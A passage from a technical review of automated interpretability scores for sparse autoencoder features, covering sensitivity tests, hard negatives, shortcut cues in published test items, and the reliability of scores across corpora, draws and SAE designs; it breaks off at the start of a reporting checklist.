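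The main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features and kept 2,061, leaving out those with fewer than 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens and those that often stopped firing when the examples were shortened. Most of the remaining features had high sensitivity, but the correlation between sensitivity and the SAEBench explanation score was only 0.24.

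Of the 1,347 features with an explanation score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or lower, and 23 had one of 0.2 or lower. Eight scored above 0.9 with a sensitivity of zero, so none of their ten new passages activated them. Three of those eight may be artefacts, because the new passages began with the words that should have activated the feature, leaving no context before them. The other five are harder to dismiss, and could score highly because the SAEBench test uses random passages as negatives, which seldom contain the feature's concept in a form that doesn't activate the feature.

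Only about 6% of the high-scoring features had a sensitivity of 0.5 or lower, which is reassuring for features of this kind. But the selection removed rare features and many that depend on longer context, and random negatives are the weakest test for those features.

Other features showed the opposite disagreement, with high sensitivity but low explanation scores. Tian and colleagues looked at these and found that most seemed interpretable. They show eight random examples with a sensitivity of at least 0.8 and a score of at most 0.6, and attribute the low scores mainly to noise in the automated test. They didn't have independent raters check these features.

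The researchers checked whether the generated text resembled the activating examples. Annotators rated 102 texts for features that scored at least 0.9, without knowing where each text came from. Of these, 62 were generated texts that had failed to activate the feature, 24 were real activating passages, and 16 were texts written for other features. The annotators rated 79% of the failed texts and 83% of the real passages "indistinguishable" from the feature's examples. They rated only one failed text "unrelated", but rated all 16 texts for other features "unrelated" or "weakly related". The check was small, and at least one of the researchers helped with the ratings, but given these results, poorly written text is unlikely to have caused most of the low sensitivities.

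Some of these failures may come from feature absorption. For example, the explanation "mathematics" might accurately describe the passages that activate a feature, but it would also cover passages about algebra, where a more specific feature fires instead.

Larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity, at 0.85 to 0.87 for SAEs with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000. The decline persisted when Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often the features fire, and it appeared in all seven SAE designs in SAEBench. Since explanation scores generally rise with dictionary size, a researcher who relied on them could choose a larger dictionary without noticing that its features are less sensitive.

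A feature's sensitivity can be 1 even if the feature also fires weakly on something absent from the 15 examples, because the generated text won't contain it. Oikarinen and colleagues make the same criticism of tests on generated inputs in general, and found that these tests are biased toward explanations that are too narrow. Sensitivity therefore complements a test on natural activating passages but can't replace it.

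### Harder passages and natural proportions

Researchers can address the bias toward strong activations by sampling from the whole range. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* gives the explainer up to ten of the strongest examples plus five from each quarter of the activation range, and spreads the active test passages over the same quarters. Paulo and colleagues' comparison suggests that sampling the explainer's examples from the whole range gains only a few points, and for some features, such as the one about leftovers, the mixture confuses the explainer. Sampling test passages from the whole range doesn't have this drawback, because it only reveals what the explanation has missed.

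The same study also uses as negatives up to 50 passages that don't activate the feature but do activate another feature with a similar decoder direction. Ma et al. (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, instead select negatives by similarity and report that this exposes biases in existing methods.

Harder negatives can lower the scores substantially. In an early experiment at EleutherAI, balanced accuracy on detection fell from above 0.8 to about chance when the negatives came from the strongest examples of the ten most similar features. That drop probably exaggerates the problem, because similar features often fire on the same text and the researchers hadn't removed passages that also activated the feature being tested. A scorer could therefore be marked wrong for a correct answer.

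In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) proposes a test that avoids this error. For a feature f and a similar feature g, the scorer compares a passage on which only f fires with one on which only g fires. The score is the share of pairs in which the scorer considers f's passage the better match for f's explanation. An explanation that fits both features equally well should score about 0.5. McCann hasn't tried the test with a language model and estimates that it would cost about 32 times as much as a single detection score.

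His evidence that such a test is needed comes from 722 features that people had described by hand. There were only 235 different descriptions, and 82% of the features shared theirs with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone described 101 features. Short descriptions therefore often don't identify a single feature, but they may still be accurate, especially as many of the features are in different layers or models. McCann also suggests dividing a detection score by the number of features with the same description, which would turn a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" into less than 0.01. That would penalise an accurate explanation just because the model represents the same thing in several places.

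Hard negatives don't show how precise an explanation is in ordinary text, since the similar passages that wrongly match it might be very rare there. Researchers could measure this precision on random passages, but for a feature that fires on one passage in 1,000, they would need about 100,000 passages to find 100 active ones. They could instead sample active and inactive passages separately and calculate precision from the results, but they would still need thousands of inactive passages to estimate a very low false positive rate. Using only random text can also lower the scores without changing the ranking, as it did in Cunningham and colleagues' test.

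### Whether weak activations matter

One argument for the usual sampling is that a feature's strong activations affect the model most. An SAE's decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activation, so an activation of 10 changes the rebuilt vector ten times as much as an activation of 1. Weak activations may also be interference from other features, in which case an explanation that ignores them is better.

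The strength of this argument depends on how common weak activations are. Suppose 1% of a feature's activations have a strength of 10 and the rest have a strength of 1. The strong ones make up 10/(10 + 99), or about 9%, of the total activation. They make up about half of the sum of squares, 100/(100 + 99), which is closer to what the SAE's reconstruction error measures. A researcher who ignores the weak activations would therefore miss roughly half to nine-tenths of this feature's activity, depending on the measure.

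The argument supports weighting activations by strength more than it supports leaving the weak ones out. Detection and fuzzing count every activation above zero equally, which exaggerates the importance of weak ones. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their measures of precision and recall. Correlation over uniformly sampled text gives more weight to strong activations without excluding the others. In Oikarinen and colleagues' test on neurons with known functions, measures that used the full activation values did somewhat better overall than those that reduced them to on or off.

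This defence doesn't justify using easy negatives. If a passage fits the explanation perfectly but the feature doesn't activate, the explanation has wrongly predicted a strong activation. This happened with all ten new passages for some of the features that scored above 0.9.

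## Whether the test items can be answered without the explanation

Random negatives are easy to reject, but a scorer normally needs the explanation to know which passages to reject. In a preprint of October 2026, Chen shows that simple rules can answer many published test items without using the explanation or the text. These *explanation-free rules* use only traces of how the software built each item, such as which tokens it put in brackets. Other language benchmarks have had similar problems. Models asked to judge whether one sentence follows from another can often guess correctly from the second sentence alone.

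Chen examined test items from Neuronpedia, SAEBench, OpenAI's 2023 neuron release and delphi, EleutherAI's open-source library for explaining and scoring features. Only SAEBench's items had no cues that the rules could use to answer them without the explanation.

### The position and number of marked tokens

The largest set is 1,001 fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia, covering 500 random features of an SAE for GPT-2 small. A typical run has 20 passages that activate the feature and five that don't. The software cut each activating passage to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the peak is on the ninth token, the centre, in 91.3% of them. The brackets in these passages nearly always include the centre token. In the non-activating passages they almost never do, because the software restarts its random number generator from the same seed each time and so brackets the same few positions.

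A rule that answers "yes" whenever the centre token has brackets reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models that had read the explanations, mostly Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, averaged 0.838.

The number of brackets is almost as informative. In activating passages (positives), the software marks only tokens with at least 30% of the passage's highest activation. In each negative, it marks the average number of active tokens in the positives, counting weakly active ones and rounding up. Negatives therefore have 3.6 marked tokens on average, compared with 1.9 in positives. Answering "yes" whenever the count differs from the negatives' count scores 0.969.

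Removing one cue can leave the other in place. Newer Neuronpedia runs for Gemma 2 2B use 127-token passages with the peak anywhere, which makes the centre rule nearly useless, but the count rule still works. The current version of delphi doesn't centre its passages by default either, but in a 32-token negative it always marks the 25th token. Only 4.3% of positives have a mark there, so a rule that answers "yes" when the 25th token is unmarked reaches

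½ (0.957 + 1) ≈ 0.978

| Fuzzing items | Rule | Balanced accuracy of the rule | Balanced accuracy of the language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, 500 GPT-2 features | Centre token marked | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| | Number of marks | 0.969 | |
| Neuronpedia, 12 Gemma features | Centre token marked | 0.552 | 0.794 |
| | Number of marks | 0.981 | |
| delphi, default settings, 50 GPT-2 features | 25th token unmarked | 0.978 | Not measured |
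| | Number of marks | 0.944 | |

The Neuronpedia figures depend on reconstructed brackets, because the website stores each passage, its activations and the scorer's answer, but not which tokens had brackets. Chen rebuilt the brackets from the scoring code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. If that inference is wrong, only the positions of the brackets in the negatives would change. When those positions are drawn at random, the centre rule falls to 0.880 and beats the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance. The count rule doesn't use positions, so its 0.969 is the safer figure for GPT-2. The Gemma result comes from only 27 runs.

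SAEBench also centres its passages on a chosen token, but shows the scorer no brackets, so these rules have no input there.

### Why matched marks remove the cue

Chen derives a limit on how well any rule can do if it reads only the brackets. Let P₊ be the distribution of bracket patterns in positive items and P₋ the distribution in negative items. Then

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ (1 + TV(P₊, P₋))

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same set of patterns. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no pattern in common.

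If a rule accepts a share q₊ of the positives and a share q₋ of the negatives, its balanced accuracy is ½ (1 + q₊ − q₋). A rule that uses only the brackets is a list of patterns to accept, so q₊ − q₋ can't exceed the total variation distance. The best rule accepts every pattern that is more common among positives than among negatives.

A researcher can build fair items by giving each negative the bracket pattern of a positive passage for the same feature. Suppose four positives have brackets on token 9, token 9, tokens 8 and 9, and token 3, and four negatives receive the same patterns. A rule that uses only the bracket positions and accepts three of the positives must also accept three of the negatives, so its balanced accuracy is ½ (0.75 + 0.25) = 0.5. The positives can stay centred on their peaks, because the negatives will have marks in the centre equally often.

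Correctly and wrongly marked passages need the same distribution of marked-token counts, not just the same average. In its early fuzzing test, EleutherAI gave each wrongly marked passage the average number of marked tokens across all examples. If half of the correctly marked passages have one marked token and half have three, every wrongly marked passage gets two, and a rule that counts marked tokens makes no mistakes. Chen proved that matched marks reduce these rules to chance, but didn't build items with matched marks or test a scorer on them.

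### Simulation scores and the order of passages

Simulation doesn't use brackets, but a token's position in a centred passage can still help predict its activation without the explanation. On the GPT-2 passages from Neuronpedia, predicting 1 for every centre token and 0 elsewhere gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations.

Suppose a simplified feature fires with strength 1 on the centre token of 20 passages and is silent in another five, with each passage 17 tokens long. A rule that predicts a firing on every centre token finds all 20 firings and predicts five that don't happen, which gives a correlation of 0.89. The rule scores lower on real features because they vary in strength and also fire on neighbouring tokens. It does best on features that fire on one token per passage.

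OpenAI's neuron data have a different cue, the order of the passages. Bills and colleagues scored each neuron with top-and-random sampling, and OpenAI published the top and random passages with the simulation results. Chen sampled 400 of the neurons and found that the files list the five strongest passages first. A rule that predicts 1 on every token of those five passages and 0 on the rest scored 0.227, while GPT-4, simulating from the explanations, scored 0.160. The rule scored higher than GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons.

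Chen thought of this rule after looking at the data, and GPT-4 can't have used it because it never saw the order of the passages. But the result shows how much of the score depends on telling strong passages from random ones. Suppose there are ten passages of ten tokens each, and the neuron fires once, with strength 1, in each of the first five and is silent in the rest. A simulator that predicts the same positive value for every token in the first five passages and zero for all others has a correlation of 0.23, even though it doesn't identify which tokens the neuron fires on.

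Chen separates the two skills with an identity:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here η² is the share of the variance in the true activations that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. The correlation r_b is between the true and predicted passage averages, and r_w is the correlation across tokens after subtracting each passage's average. For a rule that gives every token in a passage the same value, η̂ is 1, so the first term is zero and the score can't exceed η. On OpenAI's data η averages 0.288, so a rule that predicted each passage's average activation for all its tokens would score well above GPT-4.

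This affects comparisons between simulators. Chen gave the same explanations and passages to Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over fixed answer options instead of writing text. Jev scored 0.197, an apparent improvement of 0.037 over GPT-4, but 0.027 of that improvement came from the term for differences between passages. In rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values, Jev had no detectable lead over GPT-4.

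### Clean passages and shuffled explanations

To remove the position cue, Chen first considered passages that join four of Neuronpedia's stored excerpts, but the activation peaks were then at the centres of the four pieces. A rule that predicted activity at those centres scored 0.496, slightly above Jev's 0.476.

Chen then cut new 64-token passages from OpenWebText for 49 of the GPT-2 features. Each feature had five activating passages, with the peak at a random position, and five random passages. The centre rule scored 0.003 on these. The best single position for all features, chosen after seeing the results, scored only 0.015.

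| Simulator on the clean passages | With the real explanation | With a shuffled explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |

Both simulators scored almost nothing when given shuffled explanations, each of which belongs to a different feature, so they must have been using the content of the real ones. Jev earned 0.285 of its 0.331 score by ranking tokens within passages, which is the harder skill.

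The evidence for Llama is weaker. Its score couldn't be distinguished from the score of a rule given the best position for each feature, although that rule had to use the true activations. Jev's training data and architecture are also undisclosed, and two open models of the same type did no better with real explanations than with shuffled ones on OpenAI's neurons. These results show that a scorer can pass a clean test, but other scorers still need to be tested.

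Shuffled explanations were already a common control in fuzzing and detection. Paulo and colleagues found that random explanations had a median score of 0.51 on both tests, almost exactly chance. If the brackets in their fuzzing items had hinted at the answer, a scorer that followed them regardless of the explanation would have scored higher on that test.

The control can still miss subtler uses of a cue. A scorer given an obviously wrong explanation may answer "no" to everything, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5 whatever the brackets show. Given a plausible explanation, the same scorer might use the brackets to settle doubtful cases. Chen therefore requires both that the scorer beat the best explanation-free rule and that a shuffled explanation bring its score down to that rule's level or below.

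### Whether the scorers used the cues

Language models may not use the shortcut, even though it exists. The scorers on Neuronpedia averaged 0.838, far below what they could have reached by following the centre cue. Chen also checked three scorers on items from the first 50 features where the cue gives the wrong answer, but there were only 16 such items per scorer. Eleven were activating passages without a mark on the centre token, and the scorers correctly accepted nine or ten of them. The other five were negatives with a mark on the centre token, and every scorer correctly rejected all five.

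The scorers showed no sign of following the centre cue, though a test with 16 items could detect only a strong tendency to do so. Their accuracy on each feature also had no clear relation to the accuracy of the centre rule.

It is less clear whether scorers used the count cue. They tended to be more accurate on features where the count rule was more accurate, with rank correlations of about 0.3, so they may have relied on negatives having more brackets. But features that fire sharply on one or two tokens could be easier both for the count rule and for a scorer that uses the explanation as intended, and the data can't separate these possibilities.

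A model trained on cropped passages is more likely to pick up cues from how they were cut. Chen trained a small text encoder to predict which tokens activate a feature, using explanations and Neuronpedia passages for 360 features. It scored 0.526 on 100 other features. The same model trained without explanations scored 0.438, 83% as high. When Chen tested the version with explanations on the clean passages, its score fell to 0.193. The version without explanations still had the text as input, so its score also reflects which words tend to activate features in general. Anyone who trains a simulator on such data should still check it on passages cut in a different way.

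### Passages that the explainer had already seen

According to delphi's documentation, the sampler divides a feature's passages into a training set for the explainer and a testing set for the scorer. While replicating the sampling code, Chen found that it resets the random number generator to the same seed before drawing each set. For every feature Chen examined, 10 of the 50 test examples had also been shown to the explainer.

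The overlap can raise a score because an explanation is more likely to fit the passages it came from. Chen didn't measure the effect, but it should be small. If the scorer recognises 80% of unseen activating passages and all ten familiar ones, it recognises 84% overall, which adds 0.02 to the balanced accuracy. The finding concerns the current code. Paulo and colleagues ran their published experiments on an older branch, so their results may not have the same overlap.

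### An inflated level or a wrong ranking

Chen's strongest results concern how high the scores are. If a rule can reach 0.979 without an explanation, a score of 0.84 on the same items doesn't by itself show that the explanations are good. But if a cue raised every feature's score by the same amount, the scores would be too high and still rank the features correctly.

To test whether the cue distorted the ranking of the 49 features, Chen compared Jev's simulation scores on Neuronpedia's cropped passages with its scores on the clean ones. Chen wrote down the decision rule before the analysis. The cue would count as distorting the ranking only if the scores on cropped passages followed the centre rule's scores more closely than they followed the scores on clean passages.

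Scores on the cropped passages had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the centre rule and 0.73 with scores on the clean passages. The average score fell from 0.478 on the cropped passages to 0.331 on the clean ones, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower. The drop can't all be attributed to the cue, because the clean passages were also longer and included a larger share of random text.

The test would have missed a moderate distortion, because when Chen ran it on artificial rankings that mixed the two influences, it usually detected a problem only if the cue had a weight of at least 0.6. The correlation of 0.73 is lower than the agreement between two halves of the same set of passages (about 0.9), so some features changed rank for reasons other than noise. A further test, of whether the cue changes which of several explanations for a feature scores best, was inconclusive because ten passages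 per feature were too few.

Comparing two dictionaries requires ranking their average scores correctly. Chen's test covers only features from a single SAE, so it doesn't check this. The level of the scores also matters here if a cue raises one dictionary's average more than the other's.

Suppose dictionary A would score 0.70 on clean items and dictionary B 0.80, and a rule that follows the cue scores 0.98 on the cued items. If the scorer follows the cue on half of the items for both dictionaries, the averages become 0.84 and 0.89, which halves the gap but leaves B ahead. If the scorer follows the cue on half of A's items and only a fifth of B's, the averages are 0.840 and 0.836, and A appears slightly better.

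The cues could plausibly inflate scores more for some dictionaries than for others, because they depend on how features fire. The centre rule works best when nearly all of a feature's activity in a passage is on one token, so a scorer that used this cue would favour dictionaries with many single-token features. Researchers can check by reporting the score of the best explanation-free rule for each dictionary. If the rule scores about the same on two dictionaries, the cue is unlikely to explain the difference in their explanation scores.

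Scores from different pipelines are harder to compare. Jev's drop of 0.147 between two sets of passages, with the same features and explanations, is larger than the gap of about 0.1 in simulation score between SAEs and skip transcoders on Llama 3.2 1B or Gemma 2 2B. According to Chen's summary of *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, ordinary settings such as the choice of corpus affect scores more than the design of the SAE does.

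## Whether the scores are stable enough to compare dictionaries

If settings such as the corpus can change a score more than the choice of SAE does, rerunning a comparison may produce a different winner. A measurement is *reliable* if repeating it gives about the same result, and *valid* if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Counting the letters in each explanation would be reliable but not valid, because it would give the same number every time but reveal nothing about the feature. A score that changes a lot from run to run can't show which of two features is more meaningful, even if it is right on average.

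*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a 2026 study by van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, tests reliability alone and treats it as a precondition for validity. Its main measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Suppose the features' long-run average scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, and each feature's score varies around its own average with a standard deviation of 0.05. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is then 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0025) = 0.80. If the standard deviation around each feature's average is 0.20 instead, the ICC falls to 0.20. Van der Ben and colleagues follow the convention that an ICC of 0.75 or more is good and one below 0.5 is poor. A low ICC can mean that the scores are noisy or that the features hardly differ. Estimates from real data can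 be slightly negative when two scores of the same feature agree no better than scores of different features.

### Changing one part of the procedure at a time

Van der Ben and colleagues tested SAEs for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, and aimed for about 250 active features in each experiment. They used simulation, detection, fuzzing and the purity measure from *FADE*. Gemini Flash did all the scoring, and they changed one other part of the procedure at a time:

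- the corpus (the Pile, the web corpus C4, Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub)
- the draw, meaning which ten passages they took at random from the 100 that activate a feature most strongly (five draws)
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording of the explanation (the original and three paraphrases)

The table gives the ICC for each, with Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
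|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Simulation and detection scores hardly depend on how an explanation is worded. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which could have made them look more alike than they were, but the ICC stayed around 0.8 or higher for both scores when GPT-4o mini wrote them instead. Detection scores also stay fairly consistent when the explainer changes. Changing the passages reduces consistency far more, even though they all come from the same pool.

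For one Pythia feature, all five draws produced an explanation about algebra and equations, in nearly the same words. The simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18, while the detection score was 0.65 every time. The test passages must therefore have caused most of the variation in the simulation scores. This also means researchers can't check stability by measuring how similar the explanations are, even though that would take less compute than rescoring them.

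Van der Ben and colleagues also checked whether the same features rank highest each time. They measured this with lift, the overlap between two top-ten lists divided by the overlap expected by chance. For simulation and detection, the lift between draws was between 0.8 and 2.1, which means that two top-ten lists shared less than one feature on average. Between paraphrases, the top-ten lists for detection shared about nine features. Choosing the best features from a single draw is therefore largely a matter of luck, which matters even more when the scores also guide training.

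### How far these results apply to other tests

Some of the instability may be specific to how this study ran the tests. The study describes simulation as predicting a value for every token, but its published prompt has the model give one number per text. If the scorer gave only one number per text, each correlation was computed from very few values, which alone would have made it unstable.

Fuzzing scores averaged between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above chance, so there was little signal to reproduce. Paulo and colleagues had reported medians above 0.7. Van der Ben and colleagues describe their fuzzing items as taken from activating passages, like those in EleutherAI's early version, which scorers had found very hard. Their advice against relying on fuzzing alone is sound for this version, but their result is weaker evidence about versions on which scorers do well.

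With ten positive and ten negative passages, a feature's detection score moves in steps of 0.05. Many of the features must therefore tie, which makes a top-ten list partly arbitrary.

The average simulation score also changed from draw to draw. On Pythia, the five averages were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12, and on Apertus they were 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. The draws rank in the same order on both models, which would have a 1 in 120 chance of happening if the differences were random. Something probably shifted all the scores in a draw together, such as a random seed that picked passages of the same rank for every feature. This lowers the ICC, but it would largely cancel out if a researcher scored two dictionaries on the same draw, though not if the scores came from two different papers. Average detection scores hardly changed, ranging from 0.61 to 0.63 on Pythia and staying at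 about 0.60 on Apertus.

### Instability between corpora

A low ICC across corpora may reflect differences in the text rather than a fault in the score, because a feature that responds to something common in one corpus may have little to respond to in another. For one Pythia feature, the explainer described products and services when given passages from the Pile, but disclosures and directives when given Wikipedia, and the simulation score fell from 0.81 to 0.44. Another feature scored between 0.69 and 0.88 on all four corpora, although its explanation was about bacteria on the Pile and computer viruses on GitHub. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that this feature represents a broader idea of infection, which no single corpus would have revealed.

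Specialisation can't easily explain all of the instability, because van der Ben and colleagues also found poor agreement between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections of text. The corpus also determines which features get a score. Of the Pythia features they sampled, 258 fired on at least one passage from the Pile, but only 215 fired on at least one from Wikipedia. Requiring ten active passages would have excluded nearly half of the features that fired on the Pile.

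### How much depends on the SAE design

To compare these effects with the effect of the dictionary, van der Ben and colleagues scored three SAE designs on each model: a standard SAE, a Matryoshka SAE and BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active features over a batch instead of the number on each token. They then estimated how much each choice contributed to the variance in scores.

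| Source of variance in detection scores | Pythia-160M (%) | Apertus-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 60 | 46 |
| Draw | 20 | 17 |
| Explainer | 11 | 9 |
| Paraphrase | 8 | 13 |
| SAE design | 1 | 15 |

The 15% for Apertus is the largest share for SAE design in the study (the main text gives it as 11%). For simulation, fuzzing and purity, the design accounted for 3% or less. Van der Ben and colleagues describe these estimates as approximate because they didn't test every combination of settings.

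Despite these percentages, differences between designs can be large enough to measure. On Pythia, the Matryoshka SAE had an average simulation score of 0.60 and the standard SAE 0.76. That gap is 0.44 times the typical spread of scores among features, a small-to-medium effect by the usual convention. With about 250 features in each dictionary, the standard error from sampling features is only about 0.03, so the gap is about five times the standard error. The more serious problem is that the ranking of the designs depends on which score is used. On detection, the Matryoshka SAE was slightly ahead, with 0.68 against 0.66.

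The averages for Apertus also show that a change in the experiment can easily look like a difference between designs. BatchTopK averaged 0.70 on detection, and the other two designs averaged 0.62. But BatchTopK averaged 0.62 in the experiment on explainers and 0.70 in the experiment on paraphrases, although Gemini Flash was both explainer and scorer in each. Something in the setup evidently moved BatchTopK's average by 0.08, as much as its apparent advantage over the other designs.

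### Repeating the SAEBench score

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reaches a more favourable conclusion about average scores. He ran SAEBench's explanation score five times on one Gemma 2 2B SAE with about 65,000 features, drawing a new random sample of 1,000 features each time. The mean was 0.839, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.004. Three other SAEs, including one for GPT-2 small and one for Llama 3.1 8B, had standard deviations of 0.003 or 0.004. When he scored the same 1,000 features in every run on the first SAE, the standard deviation fell to 0.002.

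Chanin uses the first of these figures to calculate how far apart two SAEs must be before a single run of each can separate them. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of one run. Because he estimated that standard deviation from only five runs, he multiplies by 2.78, the 95% threshold of the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, instead of the usual 1.96:

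2.78 × √2 × 0.004 ≈ 0.016

A researcher can therefore treat a gap of more than about 0.016 as more than rerun noise. Averaging several runs makes smaller gaps readable.

The score uses only part of the scale from 0 to 1, so the smallest readable gap, 0.016, is larger than it looks. In a smaller test with 200 features, Chanin compared a trained Gemma SAE with a version that had random weights and a similar L0. The trained SAE scored 0.790. The random one scored 0.694, about the same as a scorer that answers "no" to everything would. The 0.016 gap is about a sixth of the difference between the two SAEs' scores.

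### Separating similar dictionaries

Retraining an SAE can change its score, and rescoring the same SAE doesn't show by how much. Chanin therefore trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes each training step used. He trained each variant three times from different random starting points and scored each run at nine stages of training, which gave 108 values for each SAEBench metric. He divided the variance of each metric into three parts.

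Differences between the variants accounted for 16% of the variance in the explanation score, differences between training runs of the same variant for 11%, and changes from one stage to the next for 72%. The variants' share exceeded 20% in fewer than one in 1,000 simulations of pure noise, so Chanin treats 20% as the threshold for reliable evidence. Only seven of the 34 metrics passed it: four basic measures of reconstruction and feature use, two versions of sparse probing, and a test of whether features can change one fact about an entity without affecting others.

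The explanation score came close to this threshold. Its rankings of the four variants had an average correlation of 0.67 between training runs, as high as the two versions of sparse probing that passed. But two variants each came first in at least one of the three runs, so a researcher who trained every variant once could easily have picked the wrong one. The 72% also includes real improvement during training, so the variants' share looks smaller than it should.

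Chanin also compared BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at two levels of sparsity, where the differences were much larger. The spread between these SAEs' explanation scores was 1.8 times the noise from one stage of training to the next. The ratio was at least 5.4 for the larger set of sparse-probing tasks and 14.2 for reconstruction error. If both the SAEs' true scores and the noise follow a bell curve, a ratio of 1.8 means the better of two SAEs would score higher at a single stage about 84% of the time. Chanin's description of choosing a winner from one stage at ratios below 2 as roughly a coin flip therefore seems too pessimistic for 1.8.

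None of this shows that the SAE with the higher score has more meaningful features. Chanin tested the validity of some other metrics with artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so he could calculate how well each SAE had recovered them. He couldn't include the explanation score, because these activations don't come from text.

He did find one large change that the explanation score doesn't detect. Shuffling the decoder, so that every feature writes another feature's direction, left the score at 0.790. The score measures only which text the features fire on, and shuffling doesn't change that. But the SAE can no longer rebuild the activation vector, and its score on the test of changing one fact about an entity fell from 0.697 to 0.290. The explanation score therefore reliably measures when features fire, but it can't validate the directions they write.

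### Why averages can be steady when single scores are not

The two studies are compatible because averaging removes much of the noise in individual features' scores. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.13, the mean of 1,000 independent scores has a standard deviation of 0.13/√1000, or about 0.004, which is what Chanin found. This holds whether the 0.13 comes from real differences between features or from noise, so the mean can be very stable even if the ICC is zero.

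*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) also relies on averaging. It scores each feature on only four active and four inactive passages, so one mistake on an active passage lowers an otherwise perfect score from 1 to 0.86, but it averages the scores over 1,000 features for each kind of SAE.

A different corpus, prompt or scorer can shift a whole dictionary's average score. Scoring more features makes the average more precise but doesn't remove an error that affects every feature in the same direction. Comparing dictionaries within a study is therefore safer than comparing them between studies, provided that both go through the same procedure.

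Procedures differ a great deal between papers, so the interpretability scores reported in the following three aren't comparable. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports how accurately GPT-4o mini predicts which passages activate a feature, for up to 1,000 features per SAE. In *Beyond Redundancy* (2025), Llama 3 judges whether a new passage fits the meaning suggested by the passages that activate a feature most strongly. *ScopeSAE* (2026) has GPT-4o read the passages that most strongly activate each of 100 features per method and rate the features against a rubric, which involves no prediction.

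The strength of earlier comparisons also depends on the number of features scored. Paulo and colleagues compared SAEs with skip transcoders using fuzzing scores for about 500 features per dictionary. If those scores have a standard deviation of about 0.14 across features, consistent with the spread they reported elsewhere, the standard error of the difference is about 0.009. Even the smallest gap, 4 points (0.04) on Gemma 2 2B, is much larger than that. The simulation scores covered only 50 features. If their standard deviation is 0.3, the standard error is 0.06, so a gap of 0.1 on one model is weak evidence. The agreement across four models is stronger evidence, although each result still comes from one pair of trained dictionaries.

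### Correlations across individual features

Many questions about explanation scores need more than averages. To find out whether sparser features are easier to explain, for example, a researcher might correlate each feature's firing rate with its score. Noise in the scores makes such a correlation look weaker than it is. If the firing rates are exact and the noise is unrelated to them, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √ICC

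The ICC for detection across draws on Pythia is 0.18, so a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.21. For simulation, where the ICC is near zero, the correlation would almost disappear. A weak measured correlation between sparsity and score is therefore poor evidence that the two are unrelated. Tian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between feature sensitivity and the SAEBench score, which should be read with the same caution because both measures use only 10 to 14 passages per feature.

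Scoring each feature on several draws and averaging the results would help. If the errors in different draws are independent, averaging m draws raises the reliability to

m × ICC / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

If a single score has an ICC of 0.18, averaging five draws raises the reliability to about 0.52, and averaging ten raises it to about 0.69. But averaging won't remove noise that depends on sparsity. Rare features have fewer passages to sample from, so their explanations may be worse for reasons unrelated to their meaning. This could create a correlation between sparsity and explanation scores, or hide one.

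### The strength of the scorer

Van der Ben and colleagues kept the scorer fixed, so their results probably leave out the variation that comes from changing it. In their review of earlier work, they report that smaller scorers gave lower detection and fuzzing scores in Paulo and colleagues' experiments. Paulo and colleagues' simulation scores were also lower with Llama 8B than with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

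A weak scorer also makes it harder to tell dictionaries apart. Suppose a strong scorer gets balanced accuracies of 0.80 and 0.70 on two dictionaries, and a weaker one does equally well on 60% of the items but guesses on the rest. The weaker scorer's accuracies would be 0.68 and 0.62. The order is the same, but the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06, so a researcher would need to score more features to detect it. The order could change if the weaker scorer does especially badly on abstract explanations, because scores would then fall less for a dictionary with more single-token features.

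The scorers in these comparisons date from 2024, and several studies from 2026 still use models of that generation, such as GPT-4o mini in *DLM-Scope* and GPT-4o in *ScopeSAE*. Current models might make fewer mistakes with abstract explanations, but the older results can't show whether newer scorers would rank dictionaries in the same order. A researcher could test this fairly easily by giving the same stored explanations and passages to an old and a new scorer and comparing the rankings. Even with a better scorer, scores would still vary with the choice of passages.

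### What researchers should report

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a minimum checklist for any study that reports explanation scores.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
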